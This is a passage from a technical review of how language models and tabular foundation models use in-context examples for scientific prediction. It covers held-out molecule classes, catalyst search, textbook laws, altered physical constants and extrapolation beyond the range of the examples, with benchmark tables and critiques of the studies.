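A more direct way to test a model on unfamiliar chemistry is to leave one kind of molecule out of its training. Kaszuba, Naghdi and colleagues (2024) did this in *In-Context Learning of Physical Properties*, predicting atomisation energies for molecules from QM9, a widely used set of small organic molecules. They held back esters, which contain an arrangement of atoms that the training molecules lacked, although each individual bond was familiar. They also held back all molecules with a bond between nitrogen and oxygen, including oximes, so that this bond never appeared in training.

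Kaszuba and colleagues first train a graph neural network, which represents a molecule as atoms joined by bonds and accounts for its three-dimensional shape, to predict energies from the training molecules. They then fix its weights and feed its internal description of each molecule into a small transformer with the design of GPT-2. The transformer trains on prompts of ten molecules that share a fragment. By the end, it has to predict the energy of the tenth from the other nine. It never learns from text, so it is closer to the transformers of Garg and colleagues than to GPT-5.

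If the query at test time is an ester, the nine examples are esters too, so the query resembles the examples but both are unlike the training data. The table gives average absolute errors in thousandths of an electronvolt. Chemists often consider an error of about 43, or one kilocalorie per mole, accurate enough for practical use.

| Method | Training kinds | Esters | Nitrogen–oxygen bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
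| Graph network alone, no examples | 5.7 | 147.5 | 682.0 |
| Transformer with nine examples | 21.2 | 29.9 | 97.4 |
| Linear regression on the same features, nine examples | 11.5 | 38.1 | 73.0 |

The nine example molecules cut the error about fivefold on esters and sevenfold on the second group. But on familiar kinds of molecule, adding the transformer made predictions nearly four times worse. A chemist would therefore want to know in advance whether a query molecule was of a familiar kind.

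Most of the gain didn't depend on the transformer. Linear regression on the features selected by the transformer's first layer did better than the full transformer on two of the three groups, including the hardest one. The transformer did better only on esters, which Kaszuba and colleagues had used to choose between versions of the model, so that result probably overstates its performance somewhat. The experiment supports combining a good description of molecules with a few local examples, and the method used to combine them matters less.

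Neither method could make up for a poor description of the molecule. The graph network had never processed a bond between nitrogen and oxygen, and its features for such molecules were less useful than those for esters. Errors stayed well above 43 whichever method was applied to them. Specialised models that don't use examples in a prompt also struggle. Antoniuk and colleagues tested more than 150 combinations of model and task, and the best model's average error was three times as large on molecules with extreme property values as on ordinary ones.

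### Materials unlike the examples

The next two experiments gave general language models examples that differed from the query. *Evaluating the Performance and Robustness of LLMs in Materials Science Q&A* (2024) describes predictions of yield strength, the stress at which a material begins to deform permanently, from composition. In some conditions, the model repeated the same few values for different materials. How often it did so depended on how close the examples were to the test material, and randomly chosen examples reduced the problem.

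*Evaluating the Performance and Robustness of LLMs in Materials Science Q&A* concludes that a language model given well-chosen examples can predict the properties of materials similar to those examples, but is of limited use for extrapolation. It also suggests a check that doesn't require knowing the true values: a laboratory could treat repeated answers as a warning that the model isn't making meaningful predictions. The check would miss a model that gives varied but wrong answers.

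Cha and Lee, in *Evaluating Extrapolation Ability of Large Language Model in Chemical Domain*, tested epoxy polymers made from different raw materials with different curing processes. The model had to predict a property of polymers that included a raw material absent from the data it had been given. It usually predicted the right direction of change, which its general chemical knowledge could supply, but got the size wrong. A single measured example with the new material was enough to correct the size.

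For some purposes, it is enough to predict whether a property will rise or fall. A chemist who wants a stiffer polymer can use that prediction to rule out half the candidates, then measure one of the rest and query the model again.

### Choosing the next catalyst

Bayesian optimisation is a formal version of this cycle of predicting and measuring. A model predicts the result of each possible experiment and how uncertain the prediction is, a rule picks the most promising one, and the laboratory runs it and adds the result to the data. The usual model is a Gaussian process. Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning*, replaced it with a language model that reads descriptions of laboratory procedures. Each round works as follows:

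1. The language model writes an imaginary procedure that should give a good result.
2. A program finds real candidates whose descriptions resemble it, while keeping some variety among them.
3. For each candidate, the program puts the five most similar past experiments into a prompt, and the language model predicts the result. The probabilities it assigns to different answers provide the estimate of uncertainty.
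4. A rule selects one candidate for the next experiment.

The rule may choose the candidate with the highest prediction, or it may add a bonus for uncertainty. If the model predicts a yield of 15 ± 1% for one catalyst and 14 ± 3% for another, the first rule chooses the first catalyst. Adding the uncertainty to each prediction gives 16 and 17, so the second rule chooses the second catalyst, which would teach the model more if it failed.

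Ramos and colleagues first measured how well the predictions matched known results for a reaction that turns methane into larger molecules. GPT-4o had an average error of 1.86 and a correlation of 0.65, compared with 2.22 and 0.56 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o beat the nearest-neighbour method and a Gaussian process, but did worse than kernel ridge regression, a version of ridge regression that can fit curves. Putting more examples in each prompt did not consistently improve accuracy. Accuracy rose as the store of past experiments grew, because the five most similar ones were then closer to the query. Ramos and colleagues believe the method works much like nearest-neighbour prediction.

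Modest predictions were good enough for the search. The methane dataset contains about 12,800 procedures. After 30 new experiments, the best procedure GPT-4o had found matched, on average, the yield of the 12th best in the dataset. The Gaussian process reached the level of the 33rd and Gemini 2.5 Flash that of the 36th, while 30 random picks would on average find roughly the 413th. The difference between GPT-4o and the Gaussian process is small, with yields of 19.1% and 18.2%. The Gaussian process also benefited from pretraining, because another language model had produced the numerical summaries of the text that it worked from.

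The searches often ended at a manganese and sodium tungstate catalyst that earlier papers had already reported as effective, so the model may have recalled it from its training data. As a control, Ramos and colleagues assigned yields to the procedures at random, and the search then did no better than random picking. This shows that the search needs a real relation between procedure and yield. It does not rule out recall, because knowledge of real catalysts would not help when the yields are random either.

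A dataset of about 9,000 alloy pairs was a better test because it appeared after GPT-4o's training cutoff and used an uncommon formula to calculate the property to maximise, the charge that flows between two alloys. The search again reached the top 1% within 30 rounds, and so did the Gaussian process. However, the prompts included the physical quantities that the formula uses, so the model only had to find a relation among a few relevant inputs.

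The last tests were real experiments, with results nobody knew beforehand, on converting carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. The yield of this reaction has a known upper limit at a given temperature. Two searches of a pool of 3,720 platinum catalysts each found one with a yield above 20%, close to that limit, within six experiments. Ramos and colleagues made the second pool from 360,000 combinations of less-studied metals, leaving out those known to be highly active, including iron, copper, nickel and cobalt. They started from two experiments chosen to be as different as possible, because a narrow start had kept earlier searches in one region.

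Eight rounds later, the best catalyst, a mixture of potassium, zinc, zirconium and molybdenum on cerium oxide, gave a yield of 18.0%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, searching separately, settled on the same metals in the same proportions. A similar mixture with less zinc was much less active, so the proportions mattered as well as the elements. Language models guided both searches of this pool, with no random selection or Gaussian process for comparison, so it is unclear how rare such catalysts are among the 360,000 candidates.

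## When the model already knows the scientific law

No simple law gives a molecule's lipophilicity, but many scientific quantities follow textbook formulas. For these quantities, solved examples could help a language model choose the right formula and apply it correctly. They could also lead the model to fit a trend to the numbers instead of using the formula.

### Two ways to solve a cooling problem

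Under Newton's law of cooling, an object's temperature approaches that of its surroundings, and the gap between the two shrinks by the same fraction every minute:

T(t) = R + D e^(−kt).

R is the room's temperature, D is the gap at the start and k is the cooling rate. Suppose a cup of tea is at 80 °C to begin with, 50 °C after ten minutes and 35 °C after twenty. A solver who knows the law can work out when it will reach 30 °C:

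1. The tea lost 30 degrees in the first ten minutes and 15 in the next ten, so the gap halves every ten minutes and k = ln 2 / 10 ≈ 0.069.
2. The first halving took away 30 degrees, so D was 60 and the room is at 20 °C.
3. At 30 °C the gap is 10 degrees, a sixth of 60, so t = ln 6 / k ≈ 25.8 minutes.

A solver who ignores the law could compare the readings with those of solved examples. The table shows two such examples and the query. The solver doesn't see the room temperatures.

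| Readings at 0, 10 and 20 minutes (°C) | Room (°C) | Minutes to reach 30 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 45, 27.5 | 10 | 18.1 |
| 80, 54, 41 | 28 | 47.0 |
| 80, 50, 35 (the query) | 20 | 25.8 |

The query's last reading lies 56% of the way from 27.5 to 41, so interpolating between 18.1 and 47.0 minutes gives 34.1 minutes. By then the tea has cooled to 25.6 °C. The estimate is wrong because the cooling time rises increasingly steeply as the room gets warmer, and in a room at 30 °C the tea never reaches the target temperature. With examples from rooms at 19 °C and 21 °C, the same method would give 25.9 minutes. Interpolation therefore works when the examples are close to the query, but fails when they are far apart and the law is curved between them.

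### Ten examples against none

In all sixty of Jang and colleagues' problems, twelve from each field, the model receives some readings, has to recover one or more hidden quantities, and then computes a result. GPT-5.2 attempted each problem 50 times without examples and 50 times with ten, for 6,000 attempts in total, with new numbers every time. The examples gave readings and answers but no working. In the table, "formula-based" is the share of written solutions that named an equation and derived the answer from it.

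| Field | Correct, no examples | Correct, ten examples | Change (points) | Formula-based, no examples | Formula-based, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3% | 72.7% | −15.7 | 100% | 80.3% |
| Chemistry | 66.0% | 59.8% | −6.2 | 91.8% | 81.3% |
| Physics | 85.0% | 85.2% | +0.2 | 99.8% | 93.8% |
| Biology | 71.2% | 72.5% | +1.3 | 87.8% | 74.7% |
| Geoscience | 55.3% | 68.7% | +13.3 | 85.7% | 65.7% |

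The averages combine large gains on some problems with large losses on others. In chemistry, accuracy fell from 100% to 44% on a problem about the voltage of a cell and rose from 12% to 78% on one about the extra voltage needed to drive a reaction. An analysis that allows for such differences between problems shows no reliable decline in chemistry. Leaving out the two most extreme problems in each field reduces the economics loss to 9.2 points and the geoscience gain to 4.6. The cooling problem is a weak example of the effect, since GPT-5.2 solved it in 13 of 50 attempts without examples and 9 of 50 with them.

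With examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 also did worse in economics, by 6.4 to 10.3 points, and better in geoscience, by 10.0 to 18.3 points. Their scores in the other fields changed little, rising in some cases and falling in others.

Most of the change came with the first example. Accuracy in economics fell from 88.3% to 76.4% with one example, then stayed between 72.7% and 74.7% with five, ten or twenty. In geoscience it rose from 55.3% to 65.8% with one, then ranged from 63.1% to 68.7%. This suggests that the model isn't fitting a trend, because one example doesn't show a trend. At most, a model could scale that example's answer up or down.

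A change in prompt wording may have contributed. Both versions told the model to show its reasoning, but the one without examples ended with "Solve step by step" and the one with examples ended with "Answer=". Jang and colleagues did not test the two endings separately. The evidence for the drop at 60 examples in molecular prediction has a similar weakness.

### Reading the written solutions

To find out how GPT-5.2 reached its answers, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the written solutions into three kinds: formula-based, fitted to examples, and mixed (a formula with some coefficients taken from the examples). Two people independently labelled 100 solutions and agreed on 98. GPT-4o matched their consensus on 96.

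The labels are consistent, but they don't show that the model abandoned the laws. In economics, 17.7% of the solutions with examples were mixed and 2.0% were purely fitted. Estimating a coefficient from data while keeping the law is normal scientific practice, but it can go wrong. In a problem about two competing firms, GPT-5.2 correctly derived the quantity they would sell, then estimated the benefit to buyers by interpolating between two examples with similar quantities. It answered 1,544.8 instead of 1,481.5 because the benefit also depends on how steeply demand falls with price, which differed between the examples.

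GPT-4o also put 189 chemistry, biology and geoscience solutions in the "fitted" group even though their prompts contained no examples, so the group must include other numerical shortcuts, such as fitting a curve to the readings in the problem itself.

A model's written solution can also differ from the calculation behind its answer. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, gave DeepSeek V4 Flash problems where a standard formula does not apply, and asked it each time whether the formula was valid. About half of its wrong answers matched the value given by the standard formula, whether the model had judged the formula valid (52%) or invalid (53%).

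Jang and colleagues therefore ran a test that doesn't rely on written reasoning. For 300 problems, they compared the probabilities that three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave to the correct answer and to the answer from a least-squares fit to the ten examples. Adding the examples made the least-squares answer more probable in 77% to 89% of the problems, depending on the model, and made the correct answer less probable on average. This is better evidence of a shift towards fitting, though models this small may not behave like GPT-5.2.

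Jang and colleagues also replaced the scientific terms in the problems with invented words and left the mathematics unchanged. Accuracy fell to between 2.5% and 13.8% without examples, and was between 21.7% and 40.0% with ten. They conclude that the models recognise laws by their vocabulary rather than by reasoning. That is harsh, because a physicist given three measurements of an unnamed quantity would have no reason to think of cooling either. But the test does show that fitting the examples alone was much less effective than knowing the law. With ten examples in physics, GPT-5.2 scored 26.2% on problems with invented words and 85.2% on those with the real ones, so it was still drawing on its knowledge when it had examples.

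*LLM-ACES* (2026), which describes a system that searches for equations describing change over time, also blinds some of its tests. It reports that the system exactly recovered 31 of 120 textbook physics formulas, and takes this as a sign that the language model recalled them.

### Errors within the formula, and missing conventions

Jang and colleagues attribute the decline in economics to worse methods replacing a good one, but their counts show that this is only part of the cause. Without examples, all 600 economics solutions were formula-based, and 70 were wrong. With ten examples, only 482 were formula-based, but about 105 of those were wrong. The examples apparently also harmed solutions that still relied on the formula, and these account for 35 of the 94 additional errors.

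In geoscience, examples could supply information that the formula doesn't contain. One problem gives the time a particle takes to sink through water and asks for the new time after a "depth shift". The law of settling gives the particle's speed, but not whether the shift makes the water deeper or shallower. In one case, the original time was 132.2. Without examples, GPT-5.2 assumed shallower water and answered 66.6. With examples, it found that the times matched deeper water and gave the correct answer, 197.7. Its accuracy on this problem rose from 26% to 100%.

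Laboratory data contain many such conventions, including units, signs and reference points, and a few examples are an easy way to convey them. Jang and colleagues are less positive about the geoscience gain, because 32% of the correct answers given with examples lacked a correct derivation. Their concern is justified if the user needs an explanation or will apply the method to very different cases, but the gain is real if the user needs only the number and the query resembles the examples.

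### Examples with worked derivations

All the examples so far gave only answers. To test whether showing the working would help, Jang and colleagues tried two kinds of worked example and several ways of drawing the model's attention to the formula. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three fields.

| Prompt | Economics | Biology | Geoscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 88.3 | 71.2 | 55.3 |
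| Ten examples, answers only | 72.7 | 72.5 | 68.7 |
| Ten derivations from other problems in the field | 77.5 | 69.2 | 66.9 |
| Derivations for the same problem | 99.7 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| Answers only, plus the formula's name | 67.9 | 48.3 | 77.9 |
| Answers only, after the model has stated the formula | 75.4 | 68.8 | 70.0 |

Derivations for the same problem almost guaranteed a correct answer, since the model only had to repeat the steps with new numbers. Derivations from other problems recovered less than a third of the loss in economics, which Jang and colleagues take as evidence that examples suppress recall even when they contain reasoning. But these examples follow several different formulas, so there is no single trend to fit, and the remaining loss of 10.8 points must have a cause other than trend fitting, possibly the length or form of the prompt. Adding the formula's name to the examples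 lowered accuracy in biology by 24 points, which also suggests another cause, because competition between recall and fitting does not predict that drop.

Worked examples were necessary in another kind of task. *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics* (2026) gave a language model long calculations and access to an algebra program. With worked examples, the model solved most of the test problems, performing at about the level of a first-year graduate student. The examples showed how to carry out a procedure, much like the derivations for the same problem in Jang and colleagues' test.

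### When the prompt contradicts the textbook

In Jang and colleagues' experiments, the examples always agreed with the law. A harder test is a prompt that contradicts the law, most simply by changing a constant. One task in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. Every family of models did better than chance at its smallest size, but more than half of the families did no better than chance at their largest.

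Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, extended this to 15 constants and a range of units in 19 models, and counted how often each model gave the answer that was correct before the change. On the hardest questions, which swapped constants of very different sizes, Llama 3 did so 20% of the time with 8 billion parameters, 33% with 70 billion and 53% with 405 billion. Each percentage comes from only 15 questions, and some of those questions are unfair. One redefines π and asks for the surface area of the Earth, but giving a symbol a new value doesn't change that area. Larger models may have given the usual answer more often because they were better at recognising this.

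Changes of scale pose a similar problem. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) tested eight models that answer questions about videos of moving objects. When the scale stated in the prompt was ten times larger, a typical model's answers grew only about fivefold.

Real laws also stop applying outside certain conditions. The warming effect of carbon dioxide rises almost in proportion to small increases in concentration, but for a doubling the straight-line formula gives 5.35 watts per square metre and the correct logarithmic one gives 3.71. Ran and colleagues wrote matched problems on 72 such laws, mostly from atmospheric science, with one version inside the familiar formula's range and one outside it. Sixteen configurations of open models scored 13 to 57 points lower outside the range. Between 32% and 69% of their wrong answers were within 2% of the familiar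 formula's value.

Warning the model that the familiar formula did not apply recovered at most 8.4 points. Stating the correct formula closed most of the gap, and on 17 of the laws it raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 23% to 97%. The strongest models have largely overcome the problem when they can reason at length. On 46 further problems of this kind, every frontier model with extended reasoning scored 97–99%, while GPT-5.5 without it scored 78.3%. For a user who knows the right formula, writing it out in full is therefore more reliable than giving a warning or ten numerical examples.

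In the most demanding tests, the model has to infer an unfamiliar law from observations. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, described invented worlds in everyday language to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without stating the rules. In one world, force sets an object's speed rather than its acceleration. None of the models' 45 numerical predictions for that world combined the right direction of effect with a size taken from ordinary physics. However, Gemini reintroduced the ordinary law in four of its five attempts to write down the rules.

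In Zhang's other invented world, every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value each second, so a spring that initially swings 10 cm swings 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. All 60 numerical predictions got the direction of change right, which is easy when everything shrinks, but 23 got the amount wrong. The usual mistake was to assume that the energy loses 1% a second, which would leave the spring swinging 6 cm after 100 seconds because energy depends on the square of the swing. The models described the new rule but then calculated with the old relation between energy and motion.

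Other researchers alter known laws and let models run simulated experiments. *NewtonBench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 324 such tasks in 12 areas of physics. In an altered law of gravity, for example, the force might fall with distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2. Doubling the distance would then reduce a force of 8 to 2.83 rather than 2, so a model that considers this form could tell the laws apart with two accurate measurements. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in 22 worlds with unusual forces or hidden particles, and the best model succeeded in only half of the worlds.

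Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, measured how much knowing a published law helps models recover an altered version of it. They first checked which of 118 formulas from research papers each model could write down from the variable names alone. They then added new terms to the formulas and had 14 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, choose measurements and analyse them with Python. The models recovered the published part of the law in 92% of attempts for formulas that all of them could recall and 61% for formulas that none could. They recovered the complete altered law in only 12–13% of attempts, whether or not they could recall the original.

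Prior knowledge helped the models find the familiar part of a law but made no difference to finding the new part. Huang and colleagues altered several formulas, including the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light. All 14 models found the published form of that law, but none found the added term. GPT-6 found 42% of the complete laws, much more than the average model.

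## Predicting beyond the range of the examples

A scientist who has the right law can calculate values that nobody has measured. Without a law, predictions have to come from the examples, and some methods cannot predict values outside the examples' range. Those values are often the most useful ones, such as the strength of an alloy stronger than any in the dataset.

### Methods that cannot leave the range

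The examples (1, 5), (2, 8), (4, 14) and (7, 23) follow the rule 3x + 2, so the correct answer for the query 10 is 32. Least squares gives 32, but nearest neighbour and the random forest only average example outputs, so they cannot predict anything above 23.

Boosted trees, as in XGBoost, can predict values above the largest output in the examples, but only in a limited way. Each tree predicts the errors that the earlier trees left, and the program adds up the predictions. In the table below, the first tree splits on the first input and the second tree on the second.

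| Inputs | Output | First tree | Error left | Second tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 5 | −5 | −2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 0) | 10 | 10 | 0 | −2.5 |
| (1, 1), the query | unknown | 10 | unknown | 5 |

The trees' outputs for the query add up to 15, although no example has an output above 10. With only one input, the trees cannot combine the effects of different inputs. In the earlier example, every tree puts an input of 10 in the same group as an input of 7, so both get the same prediction no matter how many trees are added.

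Both values in the query (1, 1) appear in the examples, but their combination is new. An answer can therefore lie outside the range of the example outputs even when each input is within its own range.

Transformers can predict values outside the range of the examples in their prompt, because later layers can go beyond the averages that attention produces. Whether a trained transformer does so depends on what its training rewarded.

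### How TabPFN learns to predict

TabPFN, the tabular foundation model that beat unaided language models on tables without column names, is a good case to study because its developers have described how they trained it. *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?* (2026) gives a short history.

The first version, from 2022, only sorted cases into classes, and its developers tested it on up to 1,000 examples with 100 columns. The second version added regression and handled up to 10,000 examples with 500 columns.

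Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, explain the second version's training, which ran on about 130 million artificial tables. For each table:

1. A program invents a random chain of cause and effect. It draws a set of variables and calculates each one from some of the others with a small neural network or a decision tree, plus random noise.
2. It uses this chain to generate the rows of a table and picks one variable as the output.
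3. It splits the rows at random into examples, which keep their outputs, and queries, which lose them.
4. The transformer gives probabilities for the missing outputs, and training adjusts its weights to make the correct outputs more probable.

This training pushes the predictions towards the Bayesian average described earlier, with the random chains as the prior.

Because the split is random, TabPFN rarely has to extrapolate. With 80 examples, a query has a 1 in 81 chance of having a larger output than all of them, and the same chance of having a smaller one. About one query in 40 therefore lies outside the range of the example outputs, usually by a small amount, so a model that never predicts outside that range loses very little accuracy.

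The split cannot be the whole explanation. If every training table came from a straight line, a model trained with a random split would still learn to find the slope, which also works outside the range. TabPFN's training tables come from neural networks and decision trees, whose outputs can do almost anything outside the range of the examples. Predicting values close to the known outputs is sensible for such tables but works poorly for a physical law.

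Zhang, Tan and colleagues found another sign that the choice of training tables matters. They tested TabPFN on a linear function of 100 inputs, each with a weight of 1. TabPFN did much worse than least squares, and more data did not help. They suspect that such functions were rare in the training tables, but they could not check because those tables are not public. The small transformers had a similar problem with functions of an unfamiliar form.

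### Trends and cycles

*From Tables to Time* (Hoo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) used the second version of TabPFN to forecast time series. Each moment became a row in a table, with columns for its position in the series, calendar information and any regular cycles in the data. Past moments were the examples and future moments were the queries. On a set of 97 forecasting tasks, TabPFN did almost as well as the best specialised forecasting models.

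They then gave it artificial series, with 800 known points and 200 to predict. On pure noise, it predicted the average, which is the best possible answer. It extended repeating cycles very accurately. It failed on steady or exponential growth, because its predictions stayed within or close to the range of the values it had seen. Hoo and colleagues attribute this to the random split in training.

Cycles are easier because future rows can resemble past ones. If the columns give the time of year, next July resembles last July, and the model only has to find similar rows. This depends heavily on the columns. Hoo and colleagues gave TabPFN the single input sin t and had it predict sin 2t, sin 3t and so on, up to sin 24t. It reproduced the waves with odd multiples of t and failed on those with even multiples. In each cycle, sin t takes the same value twice, once rising and once falling. At those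 two moments sin 3t also has equal values, but sin 2t has opposite ones, so sin t does not determine sin 2t. Adding cos t as a second input distinguishes the two moments, and TabPFN then recovered the even waves too.

An analyst can sometimes use the same idea to avoid extrapolation. The next value in the series 5, 8, 11, 14 lies outside the range of the earlier values, but the differences between successive values are all 3, so a model that predicts the next difference stays within the range of its examples. In exponential growth, the ratio of successive values is constant, so the model can predict that instead. Both methods require the analyst to know the kind of trend, which the model was supposed to learn from the data.

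### Exact calculations with the largest answers hidden

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested output extrapolation directly in *TabularMath*. They took 100 school-level word problems from GSM8K, a public collection, and 14 harder ones from AIME, an American mathematics competition. For each problem, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote one program to generate new inputs and another to calculate the answers. For example, a price rule turns a base price of $200, a 15% discount and 10% tax into $187. The programs produced 2,048 noise-free rows for each problem.

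In the main test, a method received 102 rows as examples and had to predict the answers for 26 others. Cheng and colleagues chose the 26 at random in one version and held out the 20% of rows with the largest answers in the other. In the second version, 96% of the correct answers were larger than any in the examples, but 82% of the queries had all their original inputs within the ranges covered by the examples.

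An answer counted as exact if it rounded to the correct whole number. The table covers the 100 school problems. Symbolic regression, done here with a program called PySR, searches for a short formula that fits the data.

| Method | Exact, random queries | Exact, largest answers held out | Median R², largest answers held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4.6% | 0.0% | −4.30 |
| XGBoost | 5.2% | 0.0% | −4.06 |
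| Average of the five nearest examples | 4.7% | 0.1% | −4.03 |
| Always the largest example answer | 1.0% | 3.9% | −1.67 |
| TabPFN v2 | 25.3% | 3.8% | −1.34 |
| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 |
| Least squares | 17.2% | 14.7% | −0.76 |
| Quadratic formula, fitted by least squares | 42.0% | 38.0% | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, given the examples | 49.6% | 39.2% | −1.25 |
| Symbolic regression | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 |

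The methods that average examples failed almost completely, as expected. TabPFN v2 did little better than always giving the largest answer it had seen, which agrees with the forecasting results. Version 2.5 clearly predicts beyond the range, so the limitation that Hoo and colleagues found has weakened. However, it still got no query exactly right in 70 of the 100 problems. Giving it 16 times as many rows raised its share of exact answers by 22.5 points on random queries, but by only 0.4 points on the queries with the largest answers. TabPFN 3 and 3.5 have come out since and may do better.

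### How R² and exact answers can disagree

TabPFN v2.5 has a good R² but gives few exact answers, while the language model GPT-OSS-120B has a poor R² but gives many exact answers. Both patterns follow from how the two scores are calculated.

If the correct answers are 90, 100 and 110 and a method predicts 91, 101 and 111, the squared errors add up to 3 and the squared distances of the correct answers from their mean add up to 200. R² is then 0.985, although no prediction is exact. A method that follows a trend closely can get a high R² on every problem without predicting any answer exactly.

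A model can also show the opposite pattern. If its R² values on five problems are 1, 1, −1.25, −8 and −11, it solved two perfectly, which gives 40% exact answers, but its median R² is −1.25. GPT-OSS-120B behaved much like this. It answered every query correctly in 32 problems and none in 49, and its median R² in those 49 was −11.1. The scoring may account for part of that figure, because Cheng and colleagues counted "unknown" as a prediction of zero. Predicting zero for all three answers above gives an R² of −150, so a model that replies "unknown" scores far worse than one that guesses a plausible number.

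The better measure depends on the use. Someone reproducing a tax rule needs exact answers, but a chemist whose measurements carry an error of 5% does not. The chemist might prefer TabPFN's predictions, which are consistently close but not exact, to those of a model that is perfect on some problems and far off on others, unless there is a way to tell which problems the model gets right.

### What the language model had to work with

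Cheng and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, with TabPFN v2.5 on the same problems. The two models did about equally well on random queries, but with the largest answers held out, GPT-OSS-120B scored 39.2% and TabPFN scored 8.9%. The language model's score fell by 10 points and TabPFN's by about 32, which suggests that the language model had found the rule in many problems.

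However, the model may not have found the formula from the numbers. The prompt showed the column names and an identifier for each problem, such as "gsm8k-000007". Column names can suggest the formula, as when prices and quantities suggest multiplication. The original word problems are also public, so the model may have seen them in pretraining. On the same problems, symbolic regression, which saw only the numbers, solved 68 and the language model solved 32. Repeating the test without the names and identifiers would show how much of the 39.2% came from the examples.

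The results by type of calculation are consistent with the names having helped. The table gives the share of exact answers on the held-out largest values.

| Calculation | Problems | TabPFN v2.5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Symbolic regression | Best simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 14 | 33.5% | 36.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Multiplying or dividing | 11 | 0.3% | 81.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Quadratic | 19 | 6.5% | 52.5% | 82.0% | 100% |
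| Ratio of quadratics and similar | 7 | 17.6% | 14.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Other, such as conditions and rounding | 49 | 1.2% | 26.7% | 58.2% | 18.4% |

The language model did best on multiplication problems, where names give the strongest hints. On linear problems it scored 36%, while least squares got everything right. Cheng and colleagues sorted the problems by the simplest formula that reproduces them, which partly explains why the matching formula scored perfectly. But the formulas were fitted to only 102 rows, with the largest answers missing, so those rows contained enough information to solve the problems.

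The test favours formulas over TabPFN. The data have no noise, so a correct formula fits perfectly and is easy to recognise. The tabular methods received an average of 45 columns, including extra ones for properties such as whether a number is even, while the formula methods received only the original inputs. PySR also builds its formulas from the operations that school problems use, including the four arithmetic operations and rounding down. On the competition problems, which often have no short formula, symbolic regression fell to 15.7%, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 18.2% and TabPFN v2.5 scored 0%.

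### Physical systems over time

Many scientific forecasts continue the behaviour of a system that changes in space and time, such as the temperature along a metal rod. A partial differential equation describes such a system. For heat it is

∂u/∂t = k ∂²u/∂x²,

which means that the temperature u at a point changes faster the more it differs from the average of its surroundings. A computer solves the equation on a grid, so a solution is a table of numbers with one row for each moment.

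Bao, Boullé and colleagues (2025), in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics*, had language models continue such tables. They converted each value to a whole number between 150 and 850, with commas between points in space and semicolons between time steps. The prompt contained no words or equations. The models were small and open, with 1 to 14 billion weights, and the main test used the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how an alloy separates into two phases.

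When given only two time steps, the models copied the format but not the physics. Their errors fell quickly as the number of steps grew to about ten and more slowly after that. From then on, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model predicted a single step ahead about as accurately as two standard solvers that were given the equation. The models' errors grew when each row contained more points, whereas a solver's errors normally do not.

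Bao and colleagues also had the models predict ten steps in a row, feeding each prediction back in. The error grew algebraically, meaning as a power of the number of steps:

error after n steps ≈ C nᵖ.

The error after ten steps is ten times the error after one step if p is 1, and a hundred times if p is 2. The error did not grow uncontrollably within the ten steps, although ten steps is short for a physical forecast.

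The solvers are a weaker baseline than they seem because they ran on the same coarse grid as the models. Comparing a model with a method that uses no physics is a better test of what the model adds. Suppose a value falls by 10% at each step, and the last three readings are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The next table compares three ways of continuing the sequence.

| Method | Error after 1 step | Error after 10 steps |
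|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 0.081 | 0.528 |
| Continue in a straight line from the last two values | 0.009 | 0.372 |
| Simple solver that knows the law | 0.004 | 0.016 |

One step ahead, the straight line's error is only about twice the solver's, as is generally true for smooth changes over short steps, so matching a simple solver on a single step is weak evidence that a model has learned the dynamics. Algebraic growth of the error is also weak evidence, because the straight line's error grows roughly as the square of the number of steps. The ten-step test is the informative one, because the straight line is much less accurate than the solver by then. Bao and colleagues did check that values change noticeably from one moment to the next, which rules out success by repeating the last row.

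Their result on heat conservation needs the same care. The total heat in an insulated rod never changes, and the 8-billion-parameter model's predictions kept it closer to constant than the solvers did. But repeating the last row indefinitely would also keep the total constant.

Values at a later time can still lie within the range of the examples. Temperatures in an insulated rod even out, so later values always lie between the earlier extremes. In the Allen–Cahn equation, values can move away from zero and leave the range. Even there, the correct answers always fell between 150 and 850, because Bao and colleagues scaled the data to those limits using the whole solution, including the part that the models had to predict.

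### Shifted tables and warnings of failure

Some shifts do not require extrapolation, because the examples still reach the part of the range where most queries fall, though they cover it thinly. Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested TabPFN on a shift of this kind, in which five-sixths of the examples had inputs between 0 and 0.5 and five-sixths of the queries had inputs between 0.5 and 1. Although TabPFN made no adjustment for the shift, it beat a method designed for such shifts in nearly every setting. In a similar test on measurements of concrete strength, with the test cases drawn unevenly from the data, its mean squared error was 2.6 in one setting, against 5.7 for XGBoost.

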